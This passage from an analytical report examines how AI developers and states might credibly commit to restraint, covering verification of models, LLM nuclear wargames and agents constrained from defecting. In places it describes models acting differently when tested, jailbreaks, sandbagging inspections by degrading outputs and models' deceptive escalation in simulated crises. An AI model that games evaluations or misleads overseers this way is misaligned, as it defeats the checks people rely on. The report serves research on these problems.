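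Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but rivals may fear it anyway. They may also treat an American company's achievements as the government's. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. A promise from a company alone might therefore do little to reassure a foreign government.

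The main difficulty is that the United States would have to make its promise while other countries could still resist it, and keep the promise after they no longer could. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A record of restraint may be poor evidence, because it comes from a time when aggression was more dangerous. Another difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a president who sincerely promises restraint may have an aggressive successor, or may change his own mind once dominance is within reach.

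Sunk costs fail as a signal here because a government that doesn't mean its promise of restraint gains more from being believed than one that does, whereas in the island case the government that meant its threat had more to gain. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30. A restrained United States would pay up to 30 to avoid it, but an aggressive one that expected to gain another 100 by exploiting its advantage later would pay up to 130. Rivals would learn nothing from seeing the United States pay a price the restrained type would accept, because the aggressive type would pay it too.

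Tying hands could work in principle, but in this example the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be above 100. Public anger is unlikely to impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate in future, which would matter less to a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

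The United States could instead hand valuable assets to a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The amount is hard to set, because a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. The United States could also wait until it got the assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. The United States might leave them there indefinitely, because it could keep using them remotely.

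### Ruling out the attack altogether

A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making the feared attack impossible or extremely difficult. In this report's terms, it would make the United States unable to attack, while the other methods would make it unwilling. Patell and Guest describe two ways to do this with AI. A country could build systems that lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design decisive new weapons, or systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

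Both versions are difficult. Dangerous abilities may emerge as AI systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably, and users have often found ways to get forbidden behaviour out of models. Even a harmless-looking research system could invent something that the armed forces could use without further help from AI.

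A rival would also need to check the guarantee. Inspecting a known system thoroughly might reveal how to build one, which the United States would want to keep secret. Even a thorough inspection of every known system wouldn't rule out a dangerous one in a secret data centre. To do that, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the whole country.

The guarantee would also have to cover later systems, because AI already helps develop its successors. A model that refuses to attack other countries might still help build one that doesn't refuse. In theory, each model could refuse to help with any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But this would be even harder than making a single model refuse reliably, and it could prevent developers from correcting a mistake or preserve bad or malicious principles indefinitely.

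Narrower constraints may be easier to check. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to determine whether an attack has occurred, and both its owner and the enemy have reasons to feed it false information. A weapon that switches itself off when it crosses a certain border only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest think governments might find it easier to agree on such limits.

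Partial reassurance might be enough if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If the rival would start a war only at a risk above 8 per cent, the United States could prevent the war by reducing the last estimate to 30 per cent, which lowers the overall risk to 7.5 per cent.

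Several modest steps, taken together, might achieve this. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into models' published behaviour rules, making it harder for officials to remove that rule, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They warn that some steps could backfire. For example, if the United States suddenly announced new limits on AI weapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to have such weapons.

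### When each side can read the other's code

Computer programs could in theory avoid many of these problems, because one program can read another before acting. The standard example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single game both defect and get 1.

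In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version in which the players submit programs that can read each other. A player could submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all others. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* treats it as an extreme example of what transparency and the ability to commit can achieve.

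Neither player has to go first, and neither has to trust the other's intentions. The commitment is conditional, so a cooperative program doesn't expose its owner to exploitation as an unconditional promise would. But the two programs must be identical, so two people who both want to cooperate could end up defecting because they wrote slightly different ones.

A more flexible program could cooperate outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise run the other player's program and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, until one run ends in outright cooperation and the rest copy it. Against a program that always defects, the flexible program defects 95 per cent of the time, so the defector gets an average of 1.2, much less than the 3 available from cooperating. Such programs don't have to look alike, but each player must be able to run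 the other's program accurately.

Players cannot all be free to respond to each other's strategies in any way they like. If one player always does the same as the other, and the other always does the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* shows that it can be enough for players to see which of several broad classes a strategy belongs to. Some equilibria then come arbitrarily close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. An outsider might therefore need to know only that an AI system belongs to the class that keeps a certain rule. However, the same result also allows equilibria that are bad for both players.

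### What outsiders can check about an AI model

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out that program equilibrium is harder to sustain when players can't fully inspect the code or when someone can change it afterwards. Both problems apply to today's AI models. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the enormous set of numbers that training produces. Someone who has the weights can run the model, but can't read them like a short program to see what the model will do in every situation.

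Outsiders can most easily check what the developer's published rules say. Publishing the rules commits the developer a little, because openly breaking them could damage its reputation, but the rules don't show whether the training worked.

Outsiders can test whether a public model keeps to a rule by asking it many times to break it. If it refuses in 3,000 independent tests, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it would break the rule less than once in 1,000 similar requests. But that estimate doesn't cover an attacker who searches for unusual wording that works and can then use it every time. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as the Volkswagen cars that Hendrycks uses as a warning did in emissions tests. And the results apply only to the version tested, which the developer may since have replaced.

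When a model's weights are openly available, anyone can inspect and test a copy for as long as they like, but they can also cheaply remove much of its safety training. The original developer's rules are therefore weak evidence of how someone else's copy will behave.

Secure hardware could help with the problem of later changes. Schlegel and Sun describe protected areas of a chip that can prove to an outsider which program they are running. The proof uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. An inspector could test a model and publish its hash, and users could then check that the model answering their questions had the same hash. A match would show that nobody had swapped the model since the inspection, but not that the inspection had found every weakness. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on the hardware itself.

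These checks are more useful to a customer than to a rival government, because the customer only needs to know about the model he is using, while the government also has to worry about models the developer hasn't shown anyone. The next section returns to the customer with Ao and Wu's model, in which it matters what people can observe about an AI agent.

### Choosing a measure that is hard to game

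Checking that a developer has stayed within a limit also requires a way to measure what is being limited. For example, if AI companies agreed to limit how capable their models could become, they could measure capability by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, one records the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and then takes

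perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. Perplexity is an attractive measure because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it from the same text and compare the results.

But a model's capability depends only partly on how well it predicts text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company could stop improving its model's predictions once they reached the permitted level and still use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at writing software or planning an attack.

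A dishonest company could also make its model look worse. It could halve the probability the model gives each word and spread the other half evenly over the vocabulary. The perplexity would almost double, but the model would still rank every word in the same order, so the company could recover its best answers. An inspector who saw only the altered probabilities would underestimate the model.

An opponent can't confirm any limit on ability by testing a model if the company can make it do badly on purpose. Winning shows that a chess program is strong, but a loss could be deliberate. A limit on computing power would be harder to fake, because inspectors can count chips if they know where the chips are. But as training methods improve, a company could build a more capable model with the same number of chips, so the limit would have to become stricter to keep the same effect.

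## How visibly restrained AI agents fare against unrestrained ones

Opponents who can't inspect an AI model can still watch what it does and plan around its habits. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

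### Simulated nuclear crises

One of the two fictional countries had better nuclear forces and the other had a larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option by how forceful it was, but the models could not see the scores. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

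The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in force was larger. A side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table excludes games between copies of the same model.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
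|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced a mild action and then took it. Its average action scored 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes how opponents "learned to trust its passivity" and escalated further than GPT-5.2 would.

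The models also rated whether their rival would follow through on its aims. Across all games, rivals rated GPT-5.2 "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time, more often than Claude (46 per cent) or Gemini (26 per cent). But its lead came from the games with deadlines. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 got that rating 43 per cent of the time and Claude 46 per cent. The two models were about equally credible in the games that Claude won and GPT-5.2 lost, so the important difference was what rivals expected each of them to do.

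Rivals had little reason to expect GPT-5.2 to respond forcefully. Over the tournament it made 241 conditional threats, while Claude made only 34. The other side backed down on the next turn after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. In one game, GPT-5.2 threatened "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons. On the same turn Claude carried out a limited nuclear strike, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons.

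Myerson recommends a reputation for both resolve and restraint, but in these games GPT-5.2 had only a reputation for restraint. Its losses are therefore evidence about restraint that isn't backed by a reliable response, and much weaker evidence about a defender that won't attack first but will certainly fight back.

### Why the scoring penalised restraint

GPT-5.2's restraint would probably have lost it ground even if its rivals had learned nothing about it, because the rules gave territory to whoever acted more forcefully. Rivals may also have escalated further because they expected no response. Payne quotes reasoning from the models that suggests this, but the tournament can't show how large the effect was. Measuring that would require comparison games in which rivals couldn't see GPT-5.2's record.

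Payne treats territory as a stand-in for anything one side can gain only at the other's expense. This made the contest for victory zero-sum, and in a zero-sum contest restraint never helps against a capable opponent. The win rates don't count what both sides would lose from a war, so a model that won after a nuclear exchange got the same credit as one that won without fighting.

Win rates don't measure the harm done to the fictional countries, but the games between copies of the same model give some idea of it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and finished almost level, in what Payne describes as a stalemate. Neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A game between two copies of Claude included nuclear strikes and ended in seven turns. The countries' citizens would presumably have preferred the GPT-5.2 game, although the comparison is rough because the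 two pairs played different scenarios.

The tournament also didn't test commitment in Schelling's sense. GPT-5.2 could choose any of the 30 options on every turn, so its restraint was a habit. Payne suspects that the habit came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Each model saw its rival's announcement only on the following turn, together with what the rival had done, so no model could commit itself first and let the other reply, as the driver does by throwing away the steering wheel.

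Claude also held back, but at a much higher level of force. In 10 of its 14 games, counting both sides of the game against itself, its most forceful action was a threat to destroy the enemy's cities, which scored 850. It never chose all-out nuclear war, yet it still won every game against a rival when there was no deadline. Ruling out only the most extreme act leaves an opponent few safe moves, far fewer than GPT-5.2's habits left its opponents.

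### Strikes just before a deadline

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one.

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Claude, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win a valuable mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, carried out a limited nuclear strike and won. In another, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, a much more forceful action, and won.

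The most extreme case was a game against Gemini with a limit of 20 turns. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, which a simulated accident then escalated to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne had programmed such accidents to happen 5 to 15 per cent of the time when a model took nuclear action. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war itself, but accidents twice escalated its actions to that level.

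These surprises harmed the opponents who had relied on GPT-5.2's restraint. Their predictions would have been correct if the model had been unable to use nuclear weapons, but it was only in the habit of not using them, so its past behaviour became misleading when circumstances changed. Anyone who treats an AI model's good record as a commitment runs the same risk.

Striking late also left the other side little time to respond. A player who breaks a pattern on the last turn doesn't have to worry about what its rivals will expect next time. If the conflict continued, the same strike could bring retaliation and would make the player's later assurances harder to believe.

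How much of the change was due to the deadlines is unclear, because Payne used different stories for the two sets of games. In the games without a deadline, the models read that backing down would damage their alliances or global standing. Some of the deadline stories involved the destruction of the state, and in one, they read that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges this problem, but also mentions early runs of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. This suggests that the deadline mattered, at least in that story.

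The number of games was also small, and a model with even chances would lose four in a row one time in sixteen. The contrast between the two conditions is harder to attribute to luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread randomly across its twelve games against rivals, the chance of all six being deadline games would have been about 3 per cent. But the games were not fully independent, since the same few models and stories appeared repeatedly. Newer models have since replaced all three.

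### How steady a model's restraint is

Another test, with some newer models, suggests that restraint can vary even when the question stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advised a country and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-5.2 and two of the newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

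The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

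Language may matter too. Payne's games were all in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

An opponent who had studied such a model might know roughly how often it chooses a nuclear option, much as someone facing a mixed strategy knows the odds. But the odds would change with the country, the wording and perhaps the language, so they would be a poor basis for trust. The benchmark tested single decisions and gave the models no chance to learn about an opponent or build a reputation, so it can't show whether the steadier models would do better or worse in a crisis.

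Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use wargames like these, run with language models, to guide policy without a safety case, a documented argument for their reliability that others can audit. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model may act as both referee and player, so that its own words determine what happens. Payne avoided this by using a fixed formula, but the results then depend on the formula. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute, and argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

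### Cooperation in repeated games

An earlier set of experiments shows more clearly when restraint helps, because both players could gain. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered AI models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in the previous section: 3 each if both cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner got 0.

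The models played against each other and against ten simple programmed strategies, including tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Each player started with two copies. After each of the first four phases, players with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The rule exaggerated small differences, so a player scoring 10 per cent above average would have about 21 per cent more copies before rounding.

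Payne and Alloui-Cros varied how long the players could expect a match to last. The table shows the results for two models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Chance that the match ends after each move | How often gpt-4o-mini cooperated | Its final number of copies | How often Gemini cooperated | Its final number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 88 per cent | 3 | 85 per cent | 2 |
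| 25 per cent | 87 per cent | 2 | 77 per cent | 2 |
| 75 per cent | 96 per cent | 0 | 2 per cent | 16 |

The more cooperative model did slightly better in long matches and disappeared in very short ones. A calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a player's opponent cooperates until the player defects, then always defects. If the match has a chance p of ending after each move, cooperating throughout earns 3 on each move, or 3/p on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 on the first move and 1 on each later move, or 5 + (1 − p)/p on average. Cooperating is better as long as p is below one half. When p is 10 per cent, cooperating earns 30 and defecting 14. When p is 75 per cent, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3.

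A cooperative player can protect itself by retaliating if the match lasts long enough for retaliation to hurt the opponent. The OpenAI model retaliated in the long matches. After cooperating with an opponent who defected, it cooperated on the next move only about 16 per cent of the time. In the very short matches it retaliated five times, and each time the match ended immediately afterwards.

A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It was more forgiving than the OpenAI model or Gemini, cooperating 63 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for the OpenAI model and 9 per cent for Gemini. Claude rose from four copies to five and the OpenAI model fell from four to three, while Gemini finished with six. Forgiveness alone therefore doesn't explain which model did best. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models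 that are now old, so the exact order is weak evidence of which model is best.

### A visible rule against defecting

In all these experiments, opponents had to infer a model's restraint from its behaviour. Ao and Wu analyse a case in which an AI agent cannot defect and the other side can see this before choosing. Their model includes the possibility that a constraint also changes how others act, which answers Hendrycks's argument about options.

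People in the model meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, each through an AI agent. Selfish people care only about their own payoff, while conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate. In Ao and Wu's numerical example, this satisfaction is worth 3, so conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 and exploiting a cooperator at 5. They therefore want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same, but nobody can see which type the other person is.

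Suppose first that no constrained agents exist. A conditional cooperator who thinks the other person will cooperate with probability q expects 6q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good only if q is 1/2 or more. Since selfish people always defect, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. Otherwise, everyone defects and gets 1, even though many would rather cooperate.

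Suppose that everyone can choose between an unconstrained agent and one that always cooperates. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with a constrained agent will cooperate, because cooperating yields 6 and defecting yields 5. A selfish person will defect and get 5. In this version of the model, selfish people never choose the constrained agent, because they would lose the chance to exploit others.

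For a conditional cooperator, using a constrained agent has both of the effects described separately in an earlier section. Suppose she meets another conditional cooperator whose agent is unconstrained. Without her constraint, they would normally both defect and get 1 each. Giving up defection would lower her payoff to 0 if he still defected, a direct effect of −1. But he sees the constraint and cooperates, which raises her payoff from 0 to 6. If she meets a selfish person instead, he defects anyway and she only loses 1.

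If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, the first of them to adopt a constrained agent has an expected payoff of 6x instead of a guaranteed 1, so adopting is worthwhile when x is above 1/6. A visible constraint therefore makes cooperation possible in a much less cooperative population than one without it, where x has to be at least 1/2.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt it, because those who keep an unconstrained agent can still cooperate with those who have adopted. Suppose x is 1/3 and a fraction m of conditional cooperators have adopted. Adopting gains 5 against conditional cooperators who haven't adopted, who make up (1 − m)/3 of the population, and loses 1 against the selfish two-thirds. The expected gain and loss are equal when m is 60 per cent.

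### Why the rule loses its users

The material payoffs, which leave out the satisfaction of cooperating, are less encouraging. If a third of people are conditional cooperators (x = 1/3) and 60 per cent of them adopt constrained agents, a fifth of the population has a constrained agent. A selfish person gets 5 from that fifth and 1 from everyone else, and so averages 1.8. A conditional cooperator with a constrained agent gets 3 from other conditional cooperators and nothing from the rest, and so averages 1. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained agent gets 3 from the constrained fifth and 1 from everyone else, and so averages 1.4. Conditional cooperators as a group therefore average 1.16.

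Both groups earn more than the 1 they would get without constrained agents, and the population average rises to about 1.59. But most of the gain goes to the people who exploit the rule. Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more gradually becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls, with the results shown in the table.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Proportion of them who adopt | Their average earnings | Earnings of the selfish |
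|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 60 per cent | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 1/4 | 40 per cent | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 1/5 | 20 per cent | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1/6 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the share is 1/5, conditional cooperators earn slightly less than they would if constrained agents didn't exist. Some still adopt constrained agents because they value cooperation for its own sake. As the share approaches 1/6, adoption dies out and everyone defects again. Without constrained agents, conditional cooperators would have remained a third of the population, since everyone would have earned the same.

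Ao and Wu note that this resembles Hendrycks's conclusion but has almost the opposite cause. The constrained agent is attractive because the constraint works, but selfish people benefit from the cooperation more than the agent's users do. The people who want such agents therefore become rarer, and the agents disappear with them.

The decline depends on strong assumptions. People's willingness to cooperate may not follow their earnings, and if it does, the change could take much longer than the lifetime of any AI product. In the model, people also meet only once, so nobody can learn to avoid a particular cheat. Its constrained agent cooperates even with someone who is certain to exploit it. Claude's hard constraints don't require it to accept a bad deal, so a business using it would be less exposed to exploitation than the people in the model.

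### Rules that others miss and rules that sometimes fail

Ao and Wu also consider the case where each person sees which kind of agent the other has only with probability r. When nobody else has adopted, a conditional cooperator with a constrained agent gets 6 only if the other person is also a conditional cooperator and sees the constraint. Her expected payoff is 6rx, so adopting is worthwhile only if x is above 1/(6r). This threshold rises from about 17 to 21 per cent if people see the constraint 80 per cent of the time, and to 33 per cent if they see it half the time. Ao and Wu's result applies in this example as long as r is above 1/3.

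Poor visibility therefore makes cooperation harder to start, but it also stops the decline in conditional cooperators earlier, because less initial cooperation leads to less exploitation. From 40 per cent of the population, their share would fall to 33 per cent if people saw the constraint half the time, and to 17 per cent if people always saw it.

Agents may soon be easier to identify. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a technical standard that requires an AI agent to provide an "Agent Card" with information such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do. People can also sometimes recognise a model from its writing style, but less reliably.

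A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect from one that others can't always see. Suppose that one time in ten, the constrained agent leaves its user free to defect, and that others know this rate but can't tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with the user, because she is very likely to cooperate too. When the constraint fails, she can protect herself from selfish people and sometimes exploits others. If nobody else has adopted a constrained agent, she expects 0.9 × 6x when the constraint holds and 0.1 × (5x + 1 − x) when it fails. The sum is 5.8x + 0.1, which is more than 1 when x is above 15.5 per cent.

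The slightly unreliable rule is therefore attractive in a slightly less cooperative population, and the decline goes further before it stops. In this example, the result holds as long as the rule fails less than a third of the time. If it failed much more often, a visible constraint would no longer be good evidence that its user will cooperate.

In the model, failures are random and users can't cause them. But selfish people who had found a reliable way around an AI model's rules could adopt the constrained agent, attract cooperation and then defect every time. If conditional cooperators made up a third of the population and everybody used the constrained agent, the chance that a given user would cooperate would be only 1/3. Conditional cooperators need a chance of at least 1/2, so those who were still free to choose would stop trusting the agent.

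### Refusing unconstrained partners

So far, people in the model have had to deal with whoever they met. Ao and Wu's last version lets either person refuse after seeing what kind of agent the other is using. If either refuses, both get a fallback payoff between that of being exploited (0) and that of mutual cooperation (3).

This makes a different outcome possible, in which everyone uses a constrained agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Suppose the fallback payoff is 0.5. Everyone gets 3 from cooperating, while a selfish person who switched to an unconstrained agent would be refused by everyone and get 0.5, so even selfish people do best with a constrained agent. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then earn the same, so conditional cooperators no longer become rarer.

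Constrained agents with the right to refuse still can't defect, but anyone who wants their cooperation has to accept the same limit. The programs in the previous section that cooperate only with copies of themselves use a similar condition.

But having the right to refuse doesn't mean people will use it. With a fallback payoff of 0.5 and conditional cooperators at a third of the population, the earlier outcome is still an equilibrium. One in six people with unconstrained agents is then a conditional cooperator, so someone with a constrained agent expects a payoff of 6 × 1/6, or 1, from dealing with a person whose agent is unconstrained. She accepts because this is more than 0.5, and selfish people still earn 1.8 while conditional cooperators earn 1.16. Raising the fallback to 1.5 wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of exploitation, since an equilibrium that favours selfish people would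 still exist whenever conditional cooperators made up more than a quarter of the population.

Refusing to deal with unconstrained agents can even let the decline continue below the point where it would otherwise stop. Suppose only 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators and the fallback is again 0.5. In one equilibrium, they all use constrained agents and refuse everyone else, while all the selfish people use unconstrained agents and deal with one another. The conditional cooperators earn 0.75 on average because they usually get only the fallback. The selfish people average 0.95 because they usually meet each other and get 1.

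The long-run result therefore depends on which of these patterns people expect. A person who refuses to deal with unconstrained agents before others have adopted constrained ones has almost nobody left to deal with. An online marketplace could avoid this problem by admitting only agents it had verified were constrained, since users would then know that everyone else there had accepted the same rule. Refusal is less useful in a military crisis, because a country can't protect itself from an invasion by refusing to deal with the invader.
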